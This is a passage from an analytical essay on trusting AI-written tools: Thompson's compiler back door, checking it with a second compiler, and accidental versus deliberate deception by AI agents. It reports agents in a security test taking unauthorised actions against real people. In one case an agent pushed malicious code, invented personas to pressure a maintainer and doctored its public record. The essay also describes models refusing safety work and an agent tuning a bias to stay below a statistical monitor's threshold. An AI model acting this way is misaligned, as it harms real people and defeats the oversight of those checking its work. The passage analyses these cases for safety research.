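Thompson's attack corrupts the executor and leaves the structure intact, unlike the attacks considered so far. In those, a network that misreports a payslip corrupts the structure, which the executor then follows faithfully. Thompson's attack therefore undermines the first premise of the argument above, which nearly everyone takes for granted when they see a fixed interpreter or a proof kernel. The attack becomes a more pressing concern when AI agents write the tools as well as the programs, as they wrote the translators in Kirsch's system.

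Engineers can still check a compiler for a back door like Thompson's without writing everything themselves. They compile the compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If compilation is deterministic, the final machine code should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If it doesn't, at least one of the two compilers has added something. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it lacks the same back door. For the same reason, a second proof kernel written by other programmers is worth having.

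### Accident and deceit

The argument so far does not assume that the model has aims of its own. Training rewards results, so a structure that produces them tends to persist whether or not it means what it appears to mean. There is plenty of evidence for accidents of this kind, including leakage in image classifiers, wrong symbols in driving models, and unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run.

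Deliberate deception would also require the model to produce a structure because of what a reader will wrongly conclude from it. The distinction matters in practice because an accidental bias doesn't adapt to the person looking for it. A purchasing agent that habitually picks the first name on the list will keep doing so while the manager counts. An agent that meant to favour supplier A and knew about the counting could stop at 42 purchases out of 100, less than two standard deviations above the expected number.

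The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from a July 2026 AISI test of how well models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had left the models' internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

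In the worst case, the agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. Reviewers can read such a proposal before approving it, much as they can read a plan. The agent looked into the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Altering a record that it knew people were reading goes well beyond leaving a shortcut out of a chain of thought.

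But it doesn't show that the model had a secret aim. AISI found that the agent was trying to finish its assigned task. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led it to believe that there was no legitimate solution, but it also behaved this way in runs where there was one. It is also unclear how far the agent believed the people were real.

AISI researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

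It is hard to tell whether the model was writing a cover story or reasoning badly in whatever direction let it carry on, as people do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were offline. Anthropic attributes these to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real. Either way, a monitor that reads the reasoning faces the same problem, because the stated justification is false and may look sincere.

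Some evidence points the other way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to engage with the safety work. Those models are older than Mythos 5, and sabotage that looked like ordinary bad code would be hard to confirm.

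Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious as the four it already knew about. But the search was narrow. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that quietly favoured one supplier in a spreadsheet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that stage selected, which makes the search less independent than its size suggests.

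The people who stopped the malicious code judged it without relying on what its author said about it, so they didn't need to settle any of this. A maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. In several of the cases, according to AISI, only this kind of vigilance kept the agent from succeeding, and no technical barrier would have stopped it otherwise.
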